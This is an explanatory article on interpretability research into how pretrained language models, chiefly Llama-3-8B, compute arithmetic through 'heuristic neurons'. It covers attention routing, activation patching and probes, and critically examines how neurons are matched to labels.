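# Heuristic neurons behind arithmetic in pretrained language models

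## The question and the parts of a model it concerns

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "226 - 68 =", Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, continues with "158". It learned to subtract while training to predict the next word in a very large body of text, some of which contained arithmetic, and no programmer gave it a subtraction routine. The correct answer alone does not show how the model arrived at it.

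The network might carry out a procedure, as children do when they subtract in columns and borrow from the next digit, or it might have stored the answers. Storage is plausible because most of the experiments use operands (the two numbers in the prompt, written op1 and op2) between 0 and 300. That gives about 90,000 pairs for each of the four basic operations, which is a small table for a model with eight billion parameters. Unlike a stored table, a procedure of that kind would also work on pairs of numbers that never occurred in training.

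Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the truth lies in between. They found that a few thousand neurons in the network's middle and late layers each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an even first operand or a result between 150 and 180. Many of these patterns fit "226 - 68 =", and the matching neurons' small contributions add up to put "158" ahead of every other candidate. They call this a "bag of heuristics" because the patterns act as rules of thumb that combine in no particular order. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and repeated the principal experiments on Llama-3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving any of the four extra training on arithmetic. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

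A few months earlier, jylin04 and colleagues (2024) had used the phrase in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* to describe a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They found 610 units that each detect, almost without error, the arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal, and guessed that the network reconstructs the board from many independent local rules. They said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the arithmetic claim is more surprising, because local rules can be enough to find legal moves on a fixed board, while no rule of thumb about numbers is likely to hold for every sum. The phrase has since spread to arguments about language models in general. For example, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) used it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* for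 the alternative to a human-like internal model of the world.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a number. In these experiments, "226 - 68 =" has four tokens: op1, the operator, op2 and the "=" sign. The model produces the answer at the "=" sign, which is the last position.

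The models in question are all transformers, which means that they process the tokens through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B). At every position the model keeps a running state, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token itself. Researchers usually call it the residual stream. Each layer adds to this state and passes it on. With $h_t^{(l)}$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $l$, the update is

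$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention block and $m$ that of its feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In GPT-J and Pythia the two blocks work side by side on the same state. In Llama the MLP block works on the state after attention has made its addition. The sum has the same form either way.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads, and each head copies some information from the current and earlier positions into the current one, in proportions that depend on the content. Information never moves from later positions to earlier ones, so the position of "226" receives nothing about "68".

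The MLP block works at one position at a time and has no access to the others. If an MLP block is to compute anything from both operands, attention must first bring them to the same place. Inside the block are a large number of neurons, around 14,000 per layer in Llama-3-8B. An MLP neuron does very little. It compares the running state with a fixed pattern of its own, and the result is a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, its value vector, to the running state, scaled by that activation. The output of the whole block is the sum over its neurons,

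$$m = \sum_n h_n\, v_n,$$

with $h_n$ for the activation and $v_n$ for the value vector of neuron $n$. Training fixes the value vectors, and only the activations change from one prompt to the next. This is what makes single neurons open to study at all. To find out what a neuron contributes to "226 - 68 =", one needs its activation on that prompt and its value vector, and nothing more.

After the last layer the model rescales the running state and converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

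$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter here. If the logit of "158" rises by 1 while the rest stay put, the odds of "158" against any other token grow by a factor of about 2.7, whatever they were before. A modest push can therefore decide between two close candidates, and has no visible effect when one token is far ahead.

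### Why the numbers are single tokens

Language models often split long numbers into several tokens, and how they do so varies by model. Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, while GPT-J and Pythia have one for every integer up to about 520. Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts whose operands and result are each a single token, which excludes negative results and results above the limit. This filter is severe for multiplication. In Llama 3, it keeps 12 × 34 (408) but excludes 45 × 67 (3,015). Division results are rounded down to a whole number, so the correct answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" is 11.

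The benefit is that the model gives its whole answer in one prediction. A longer answer would take at least two predictions, the second made with the first part of the answer already in the text, so the computation would spread over several positions. The answer's probability would also be hard to measure, since no single prediction would give it. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) had to restrict its results to single digits for the first LLaMA model, which treats every digit as a separate token. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses three Llama 3 models to avoid this problem.

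A single-token answer does not guarantee that the model computes it at the last position. Both operands are available at the position of "68", so a model could subtract there and copy the result to the "=" sign. In *All for One*, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of possibility on arithmetic without written-out reasoning. They suppressed input-specific computation in the early layers, let information travel between positions only in a few middle layers, and forced all later computation to happen at the last token. The reduced network kept high accuracy on a wide variety of these tasks, which is good evidence that the last position is the right place to look. This holds for plain arithmetic, but according to Naganna and colleagues, the same reduced network fails on word problems and code.

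The restriction also limits how far the findings apply, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. Column arithmetic depends on splitting a number into digits, and a model that receives "226" as one symbol doesn't get the digits separately. Models that take in numbers digit by digit may well do arithmetic differently, and results from three-digit tokens are weak evidence about them.

### Swapping and silencing components

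Researchers learn which parts of a network matter for a task by interfering with them and watching the output. The parts that together carry out the task form the circuit for that task.

Activation patching replaces the activation of one component with the activation it had on another prompt. For example, one runs the model on "21 + 17 =", saves the output of one MLP block at the last position, then runs "226 - 68 =" with the saved output in place of the block's own. If "158" loses probability and "38" gains it, the block carries information that matters for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues score the change with a formula from Stolfo and colleagues. With $r$ for the correct result (158), $r'$ for the result of the other prompt (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ for the probabilities before and after the swap,

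$$E = \frac{G + L}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1, \qquad L = \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1.$$

$G$ grows as the other prompt's answer gains probability, and $L$ grows as the correct answer loses it.

If the probability of "158" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of "38" rises from 0.001 to 0.003, both terms equal 2, so the effect is 2, even though "38" is still a very unlikely answer. A measure of relative changes could in principle exaggerate shifts in tiny probabilities. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement on logits and found that the same components had the largest effects.

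Patching thousands of neurons one by one is slow, so Naganna and colleagues first use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap from a gradient. They then run exact patching only on the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer.

Ablation switches a component off. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, so a neuron with an activation of 4 on "226 - 68 =" adds nothing to the running state. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many prompts. If the average is 1.5, the neuron adds 1.5 times its value vector on every prompt. Mean ablation is gentler because it removes only what varies with the prompt, while zero ablation also removes the constant part of the neuron's output, which later layers may depend on. Nikankin and colleagues use mean ablation, with averages over all four operations, to test whether a circuit is complete, and zero ablation to knock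 out neurons of a given type.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance survives when one mean-ablates everything outside the circuit. The yardstick is the normalised logit, $NL$, which is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. It equals 1 when the correct answer comes first. For a circuit $c$,

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

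where $M$ is the intact model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component mean-ablated. If the normalised logit is 0.2 with everything ablated, 0.92 with only the circuit intact and 1 in the full model, faithfulness is 0.72/0.8, or 0.9.

Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 for the arithmetic circuit of Llama-3-8B and describe this as 96% of the model's performance. This is slightly generous, because a normalised logit below 1 means that some wrong token has overtaken the right one. A circuit can therefore score well and still get a fair number of sums wrong. The score shows that the correct answer stays near the top. Papers also differ in what they ablate. Naganna and colleagues leave all attention heads and the first half of the MLP blocks untouched, so their faithfulness scores test a smaller part of the model.

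### What earlier studies had located

Stolfo and colleagues were the first to apply these methods to arithmetic in pretrained models. They asked GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-7B and a version of LLaMA with extra arithmetic training questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?", and patched every attention and MLP block at every position. At the last token, attention blocks in the middle layers and MLP blocks in somewhat later layers stood out. To separate information about the operands from information about the result, they chose pairs of prompts with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, the later MLP blocks' share of the total MLP effect at the last token dropped from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the effect of attention hardly changed. So attention carries the operands, and the late MLP blocks add something about the result. On factual questions, such as which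 country a capital belongs to, the same blocks' share was only 4.2%. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, examined single attention heads in two LLaMA-2 models. They compared sentences like "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions in which "nothing" replaces "plus", and found that fewer than 5% of the heads mattered much, along with the MLP blocks after them. Knocking these components out cut accuracy by around 70%. The heads attended mainly to operands and operators, and the output of the MLP blocks came to resemble the token of the correct answer. Neither study explains how the MLP blocks get from the operands to the result. Stolfo and colleagues ranked individual neurons, but only to check whether the same ones mattered for different tasks, and left open what any of them responds to. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*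 takes up this question.

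## How the operands reach the last position

Attention has to bring the operands and the operator of "226 - 68 =" to the last position before any neuron there can respond to them. Nikankin and colleagues traced the route in Llama-3-8B by activation patching on 100 prompts per operation, all of which the model answers correctly. The first layer's MLP block adds numerical information to each operand at the operand's own position. A few attention heads then copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. Researchers usually count layers and heads from 0, so the first MLP block is in layer 0, and L16H21 means head 21 of layer 16.

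### What the first MLP block adds to a number

Few of the neurons in this block matter for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time and found that a circuit with only the most important 1% of them still reached high faithfulness. To see what these neurons respond to, they ran the numbers from 0 to 300 through the model and recorded the activations. Neuron 6206 fires for numbers near 17 or 170, neuron 7101 for numbers above 100, and neuron 8969 for numbers ending in 8. In "226 - 68 =", neuron 7101 should therefore fire at the position of "226" and neuron 8969 at the position of "68".

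The first MLP block processes each number in isolation. In Llama, information about a token's position enters only through attention, and no important head moves anything between the operands before this block. The block therefore adds the same information to "68" whether it is op1 or op2, so Nikankin and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, the vector that initially represents a token. After layer 0, the state at "68" reflects properties such as "ends in 8" as well as the token's identity.

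They suggest that the later heuristic neurons build on these features. For example, a late neuron that fires when op2 ends in 8 would have little left to compute if the state already encodes that property. The patching results fit this idea, but they show only that the first block's neurons matter, not which later neurons use which feature. A large effect at the operand positions is also unsurprising, because the operands are what differs between the two prompts, as Stolfo and colleagues noted when they found such an effect in GPT-J.

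### Three heads and what they carry

Three attention heads matter for all four operations. From the last position, L2H2 attends to the operator, L15H13 to op2 and L16H21 to op1. The operator therefore arrives in layer 2, long before the operands arrive in layers 15 and 16. Llama's MLP blocks run after attention within each layer, so the MLP block of layer 16 is the first that can combine information from all three heads.

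A head that copies from the position of "68" could carry more than 68, such as information about 226 or a partly completed subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing all earlier attention into the position each head copies from. The circuit performed as well as before, so each head carries only information from the token at that position.

This affects how one should read the patching effect $E$. If a swap divides the probability of "158" by $a$ and multiplies the probability of "38" by $b$, the formula reduces to

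$$E = \frac{a + b}{2} - 1.$$

Patching only L16H21 in "226 - 68 =" with its output from "21 + 17 =" gives the last position 21, a minus sign and 68. Subtracting these doesn't give 38, so the probability of "158" should fall sharply while "38" gains little. If "158" falls from 0.9 to 0.03 and "38" doesn't change, $a$ is 30, $b$ is 1 and the effect is 14.5, all of it from the drop in "158". Patching a late MLP block that already writes information about the result can also raise the probability of "38". This may partly explain why Nikankin and colleagues found larger effects for MLP blocks than for attention heads, though a single head is also a much smaller component than a whole MLP block.

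### How many heads the circuit needs

The circuit includes more than the three general heads. Nikankin and colleagues kept all the MLP blocks, added heads a few at a time and measured faithfulness. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, and reached 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96 respectively. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. The overall average of 0.96 is for a pooled circuit containing every head that any of the four operations uses, which by their lists is 22 of the model's 1,024 heads.

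The role of the additional heads is less clear, because Nikankin and colleagues describe attention patterns only for the three general heads. The subtraction circuit includes two heads in layer 13 and one in layer 14. The multiplication circuit also includes five heads in layers 17 to 22, and the division circuit includes one in layer 18. These later heads do not fit Nikankin and colleagues' statement that the circuit contains only MLP blocks from layer 16 on. The statement is roughly true for addition and subtraction, where the last head is L16H21, but in multiplication attention seems to keep contributing for several more layers.

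### Reading the answer with a probe

To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states. Each probe predicted the answer from 1,000 possibilities. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position on 80% of the prompts the model answered correctly and tested it on the rest. The probes were accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. In the other three models, the answer also became readable about halfway through the network, from layer 39 of 80 in Llama-3-70B, layer 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J.

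A successful probe shows that a state contains enough information to predict the property, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, since researchers train the probe separately from the model and without using the model's own task. A probe can also memorise patterns in its training data, although linear probes are less prone to this than more complex ones. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a state may also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. That concern is minor here because the model produces the answer from this position.

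A more specific problem is that the probe may do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose the state at the last position held $a$ and $b$ as accurate quantities along two separate directions, and the model had not yet added them. A linear probe could give each candidate answer $r$ the score

$$z_r = r(a+b) - \frac{r^2}{2},$$

which is linear in $a$ and $b$ and highest when $r = a + b$. Such a probe would find the right sum as soon as both operands had arrived, and in Llama-3-8B that happens in layer 16. Whether the model's states represent magnitudes so precisely is doubtful, and the trick would not work for addition and subtraction at once, since the sign in front of $b$ depends on the operator. Still, the probe result alone can't separate the arrival of the operands from the completion of the sum.

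Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. So the probe's failure at the position of "68" does not prove that the model computes nothing there. Proving that requires intervening in the model's computation.

### When the operands move

In *All for One*, Mamidanna and colleagues measured how many layers can pass before information about the operands has to move to other positions. They replaced the state at each position with its average over many prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The position of "68" then keeps what the early layers compute from "68" in an arithmetic prompt but loses all information about 226. They developed the test on sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The model tolerated the averaging through layer 14, but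 performance collapsed when they extended it to layer 15. With averaging through layer 14, letting the last position read from the other positions only in layers 15 and 16 preserved almost the full performance. Reading in only one layer was not enough.

They then removed attention heads from these two layers one at a time, choosing the least important remaining head each time. They could remove 59 of the 64 heads before accuracy on the three-number sums fell below 95%. The five that remained included L15H13, which attended to op2, and L16H21, which attended to op1, as Nikankin and colleagues had found with two-number prompts. Another head, L15H3, attended to the third number. The two groups used quite different methods, so their agreement on L15H13 and L16H21 is stronger evidence than either result alone.

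Head L2H2 copies the operator in layer 2, but this need not contradict the long waiting period. Mamidanna and colleagues varied only the numbers when they computed their averages and kept the operator fixed, so the averaged state at the "=" sign can still reflect a minus sign. Their experiment therefore shows when the operands move but gives little evidence about when the operator arrives.

The early layers apparently prepare each token for arithmetic in a way that depends on the presence of a sum but not on the particular numbers in it. Mamidanna and colleagues also tried cruder substitutes for this processing, such as copying each token's embedding straight past these layers or running each token through them by itself. None of these preserved any of the model's performance.

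The reduced network works less well for some operations than for others, as the table shows. The faithfulness scores in the last two columns are not comparable because Nikankin and colleagues use the normalised logit, while *All for One* applies a stricter test, counting how many of the full model's correct answers the reduced network also gets right.

| Operation | Heads in the circuit | Of these, after layer 16 | Faithfulness, Nikankin and colleagues | Faithfulness, *All for One* |
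|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Division | 6 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Multiplication comes last by both measures. It also has the most heads after layer 16, all of which the reduced network cuts off. That would explain much of the gap but not all of it, because addition has no late heads and still does slightly worse than division. The reduced network also works on sums in words, such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is". But on short word problems and Python code, it gets at most 2% of the full model's correct answers, so those tasks must require something that this route does not supply.

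Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, checked the timing on three-digit addition without any averaging. Yan replaced the state at the last position with the state from a different sum. The model never gave the other sum's answer when this was done in the early layers, but always did after a sharp boundary. Replacing the states at all the other positions showed the opposite pattern. Yan also switched off attention from a given layer to the end of the network. Accuracy dropped to about zero when the cut started at layer 17 and stayed at 99.9% or more when it started at layer 18. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so the last attention block the model needs would be layer 16 when counting from 0, which is the layer that contains L16H21. The paper is inconsistent about the boundary, so this match could be off by one layer. It also covers only addition, so it doesn't bear on the late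 heads for multiplication.

### The route in other models

The same stages appear in other models, but they are less sharply separated. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues had to start the transfer earlier, after nine layers of waiting, and let it run for seven or eight layers instead of two. Even then, the reduced networks kept only 44% to 79% of the models' correct answers, and both full models are poor at arithmetic.

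Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's running state into logits, to find the top token at the last position after every attention and MLP block. Op1 was the top token after at least one attention block in 49% of the prompts, and op2 was in 45%. Neither operand appeared among the top tokens after any MLP block, which is consistent with attention carrying the inputs and the MLP blocks working on them. They found no such division in GPT-2 XL, which can't do simple arithmetic.

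In 64% of cases, the logit lens only ever ranked one of the two operands first. Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that the model treats this operand as the argument of a function and represents the other one implicitly. The result doesn't show that the second operand takes a different route, because the logit lens detects an operand only if its copy resembles the output token for that number. A head that passes on features like "above 100" and "ends in 8" could deliver everything the later neurons need without "68" ever ranking first. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped attention outputs between prompts, they found that layers 12 to 19 mattered for bringing the inputs to the last position.

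### When the inputs turn into an answer

None of these experiments identifies the layer where the last position switches from holding two operands to holding a result. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for this layer in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. They used addition prompts and calendar questions such as "what month is six months after August?". For each input, they searched for a small set of directions in the running state such that swapping their contents between prompts made the model answer as if only that input had changed. Unlike a probe, this kind of swap tests whether the model uses the information.

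The offset ("six" in the example) reached the last position in layer 15. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could swap either input of a calendar question with more than 95% success. Just after that block, the success rate for the input month was about 80 points lower, and swapping the output worked almost every time. Addition followed the same pattern. On this evidence, the MLP block of layer 18 does much of the combining, two layers after a probe could first read the answer in Llama-3-8B. The gap may mean little because the two models were trained differently, but it would also appear if the probes were doing some of the adding themselves.

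## What a single heuristic neuron does

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce the answer by patching each MLP neuron in layers 16 to 31 separately at the last position. They kept the 200 with the largest average effect in each layer, which gives 3,200 neurons per operation, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers.

The researchers made a separate list for each operation because, by their count, about 45% of the important neurons for an operation are unique to it. The overlap score behind this figure suggests more sharing. On average, 54% of the neurons on at least one of two operations' lists are on both, so two lists of 3,200 neurons each share about 2,240, or 70%.

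### From activation to token scores

The output of an MLP block is the sum of its neurons' value vectors, each scaled by the neuron's activation. In GPT-J and Pythia, which have plain MLP blocks, the activation is

$$h_n = \sigma(x \cdot k_n),$$

where $x$ is the running state that enters the block and $k_n$ holds the input weights of neuron $n$. The product $x \cdot k_n$ is large when the state contains the pattern that the weights pick out. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero, so the neuron adds next to nothing unless its pattern is present.

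Llama uses gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights, $g_n$:

$$h_n = \sigma(x \cdot g_n)\,(x \cdot k_n).$$

The first factor works as a gate. When it is near zero, so is the activation, whatever the second factor is. When the gate is open, the activation takes the sign of the second factor, so a gate of 3 and a second factor of -2 give an activation of -6. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its value vector from the running state. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) plots the activations of one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3-8B on addition prompts, and they range from about -5 to 2.

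Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron as an entry in a memory, an idea from a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues. The input weights are the key, which determines when the entry applies, and the value vector is what the neuron then writes. Geva's group found keys that respond to particular topics or phrases, with values that favour words likely to come next. In arithmetic, a key would respond to a numerical pattern, and its value would favour numbers that fit the pattern. Gated neurons have two sets of input weights and therefore no single key. Nikankin and colleagues multiply the two resulting factors to get the activation, and otherwise interpret these neurons the same way.

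The logit lens also works on a value vector and shows which numbers it favours. The model compares its final state with one output vector $u_i$ per token, and the logit lens applies the same comparison directly to the value vector $v_n$. The score of token $i$ is $v_n \cdot u_i$, and the neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit is

$$h_n\,(v_n \cdot u_i).$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and its value vector gives "158" a score 0.05 higher than "148". The neuron then raises the logit of "158" relative to "148" by 0.2, which increases the odds of "158" against "148" by about 22%. This ignores the rescaling the model applies to its final state, so the real effect would differ in size.

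The logit lens captures nearly all of the effect of a neuron in layer 31, the last layer, because only the rescaling comes after it. A neuron in layer 16 also changes the input of 15 later layers, and the logit lens doesn't measure that part of its effect.

### Five types of pattern

To see what makes a neuron fire, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation at the last position for pairs of operands between 0 and 300 and plotted it as a heat map, with op1 on one axis and op2 on the other. A neuron that responds to only one operand produces horizontal or vertical stripes, while one that responds to the result of an addition or subtraction produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum or difference lie on a diagonal. They looked through the maps and sorted the patterns they recognised into five types. The table gives examples from Llama-3-8B, where L31 N9208 means neuron 9208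 in layer 31.

| Neuron | Operation | Top five number tokens in the value vector | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L31 N9208 | Addition | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 | Result 240 to 270; result 250 to 300; tens digit of result is 5 |
| L29 N1647 | Subtraction | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 | Result divisible by 8 |
| L31 N2919 | Addition | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 | Tens digit of result is 6; result ends in 64 |
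| L30 N8806 | Subtraction | 0, 000, 006, 002, 004 | Identical operands; result is 0 |
| L24 N9306 | Division | 8, 446, 770, 7, 740 | Result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |
| L17 N1463 | Addition | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 | op1 has remainder 2 modulo 5; so does op2 |
| L16 N10226 | Addition | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873 | op1 0 to 50; op1 0 to 100; op2 0 to 100 |

A range neuron fires when an operand or the result lies between two limits. Modulo and digit-pattern neurons can also respond to either an operand or the result. L24 N12439 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as "226 - 68 =", and raises the logits of the tokens in that range. Nikankin and colleagues tested ranges with lengths of 10, 30, 50 and 100, or 2, 10 and 100 for division, where the results are mostly small. The ranges overlap but do not cover every possible pair of limits, so a neuron that fires when op2 is between 105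 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". The labels can be rough. The ten numbers that L31 N9208's value vector promotes most are 250 to 259, but none of the neuron's three labels describes that set.

A modulo neuron fires when a value leaves a certain remainder after division by $n$. Its activation repeats at regular intervals along the number line, so one can also describe it as a wave. The tested values of $n$ are 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. Nikankin and colleagues left out 12, 14 and everything from 16 upwards because no neuron matched. A later search found no neurons for remainders modulo 3 or 7. L29 N1647 is labelled "result divisible by 8" in subtraction, so it should contribute little to "158". Its ten top tokens are all multiples of 16, which would be unlikely if the value vector favoured every multiple of 8 equally. In multiplication, the ten top tokens of L30 N9988 are all multiples of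 13, and the neuron is labelled for divisibility by 13 in op1, op2 and the result. If either operand is divisible by 13, the product always is too.

A digit-pattern neuron fires when a number matches a three-character template in which a dot stands for any digit. The template "1.2" fits 102, 112 and so on through 192. Shorter numbers get leading zeros, so 64 counts as 064. This type also covers remainders modulo 10 and 100, since these are just the last digit and the last two digits. For example, neuron L31 N2919 matches ".6." and ".64". Seven of its top ten tokens end in 63 and the other three in 64.

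An identical-operands neuron fires when op1 equals op2, and what it promotes depends on the operation. L30 N8806 promotes "0" in subtraction. Its two labels, equal operands and a result of 0, describe the same subtraction prompts, so the second label adds no information.

The last type, multi-result, applies only to division. Such a neuron promotes two to four results that have no obvious connection, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8 for L24 N9306. Nikankin and colleagues choose the set from the results of the prompts on which the neuron contributes most. No other type takes its parameter from the neuron being labelled. This makes a match easier to find, particularly because 0 and 1 are the answers to about three quarters of all division prompts.

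### Direct and indirect heuristics

The first five neurons in the table and L24 N12439 are direct heuristics. Their activation depends on both operands, and their value vectors contain numbers that are correct or nearly correct answers when the neurons fire.

L17 N1463 is an indirect heuristic. It responds to operands that end in 2 or 7 (remainder 2 modulo 5). The sum of two such numbers always ends in 4 or 9, but nine of the neuron's top ten tokens end in 2, so its value vector resembles the operands more than the answer. The top tokens of L16 N10226, which responds to small operands, have no visible pattern. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons often write features of an operand for later layers to use. This is plausible for neurons in layers 16 and 17, since many layers follow them. However, they infer it from the lack of suitable answers in the value vectors, and do not trace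 which later neurons use the features.

A neuron that detects a pattern in one operand may push towards the answer directly as well as informing later layers. L25 N1402, for example, responds in division when op2 is at most 10. Its top ten tokens (23, 33, 38, 08, 22 and so on) are all two characters long, and dividing a number up to 300 by a small one usually gives a result with about two digits, so the pattern in op2 alone can narrow down the answer.

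Labels about the result are much more common than labels about the operands, at least in addition. Naganna and colleagues applied the same classification to 784 neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter for addition whether the problem appears in symbols, words or Python code. On symbolic prompts they counted 2,304 labels, of which 1,813 concern the result. Digit patterns in the result are the largest group, with 808 labels, followed by remainders of the result, with 596. There are more digit-pattern labels than neurons, so at least one neuron must have more than one such label.

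### Matching neurons to patterns

Looking at heat maps works for a few dozen neurons but not for several thousand, so Nikankin and colleagues automated the matching. For each operation, their algorithm compares every neuron with every possible label, such as "result from 150 to 180" or "op1 is even". It tests L24 N12439 against the first of these labels as follows.

The algorithm first records the neuron's activation on every subtraction prompt. Because the label concerns the result, it then multiplies each activation by the value vector's score for the correct answer, such as "158" for "226 - 68 =". The product is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer. For labels that concern an operand, the algorithm uses the activation alone, since an indirect heuristic need not favour the answer.

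Next, the algorithm lists all prompts that fit the label. With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 subtraction prompts, and 4,216 of them have a result from 150 to 180. It then takes the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron's contribution is largest and counts how many are on both lists. The score is this count divided by 4,216. The neuron gets the label if the score is at least 0.6, so at least 2,530 of the top 4,216 prompts for L24 N12439 must have a result from 150 to 180.

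A neuron can pass even if 40% of its strongest prompts lie outside the range. Because the two lists have the same length, it then also misses 40% of the prompts inside the range, which could include "226 - 68 =". The score also depends only on the order of the prompts. A neuron that contributes far more on 150 to 180 than elsewhere gets the same score as one that contributes only slightly more there, as long as the same prompts rank highest.

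With this method, Nikankin and colleagues gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. A neuron can have several labels, and the 594 addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues could label had nearly four each on average. Some of these neurons may respond to several patterns, but many of the labels are near-duplicates, such as the overlapping ranges of L31 N9208.

### How demanding the threshold is

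Nikankin and colleagues could not check their labels against correct ones, because there is no independent record of what each neuron does. They estimated false matches and missed ones by hand and chose a threshold of 0.6 as a compromise between the two. They do not report a chance baseline, which would show how much of the 91% to expect from neurons that do not implement the patterns.

The same threshold is much harder to reach by chance for some labels than for others. If a neuron's activations were unrelated to the numbers, the expected overlap would equal the share of all prompts that fit the label. The next table gives this share for five labels in subtraction, counting only prompts with results of 0 or more.

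| Label | Prompts that fit | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap needed | Needed, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical operands | 301 | 0.7% | 60% | 91 times |
| Result from 150 to 180 | 4,216 | 9.3% | 60% | 6.5 times |
| Result divisible by 8 | 5,814 | 12.8% | 60% | 4.7 times |
| op1 is even | 22,801 | 50.2% | 60% | 1.2 times |
| op2 from 0 to 100 | 25,351 | 55.8% | 60% | 1.1 times |

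A neuron that passes the test for identical operands almost certainly responds to equal operands, or something very close to that. The label "op1 is even" is much weaker evidence, because a neuron can get it even when op1 is odd in 40% of the prompts that activate it most strongly.

Pure noise would not produce even the weak labels. The lists for "op1 is even" contain 22,801 prompts, so a random neuron's overlap would hardly ever differ from 50% by more than a percentage point. Neurons that respond to something else are a more serious risk. For example, if a neuron's activation grows with the result of the subtraction, about 70% of its top 25,351 prompts have an op2 between 0 and 100, because large results require a small op2. The neuron would get the label "op2 from 0 to 100" without responding to op2 in particular.

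For some labels the test, as Nikankin and colleagues describe it, cannot fail. Suppose a share $p$ of all prompts fits a label. The neuron's top list then has the same share $p$ of the prompts, and at most $1-p$ of them can come from outside the label. The overlap is therefore at least

$$\frac{p-(1-p)}{p} = 2 - \frac{1}{p},$$

which exceeds 0.6 once $p$ is above about 0.71. In multiplication, about 76% of the prompts with a single-token answer have an even result, because a product is odd only if both operands are. Any neuron at all would then have an overlap of at least 68% with "result is even". L21 N12521, a multiplication neuron, has this label as well as "result from 150 to 180". Four of its top ten tokens are odd, and the range describes it much better.

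In Naganna and colleagues' rerun, all 733 multiplication neurons in Llama-3-8B got a label, as did all those in the two smaller Llama models. Automatic matches of this sort would explain that, but not why other neurons got no label. In division, nearly all results are between 0 and 100, so the label for that range should be automatic too, yet Naganna and colleagues could label only 424 of 768 division neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also show a multiplication neuron and a division neuron that received no label. The program probably contains a restriction that the published description omits, and without knowing what it is, we can't tell how many of the labels are automatic.

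The rates in the rerun also vary by operation, from 55% of the neurons for division to 76% for addition, 95% for subtraction and 100% for multiplication. These rates are not directly comparable with the 91%, because Naganna and colleagues selected their neurons differently.

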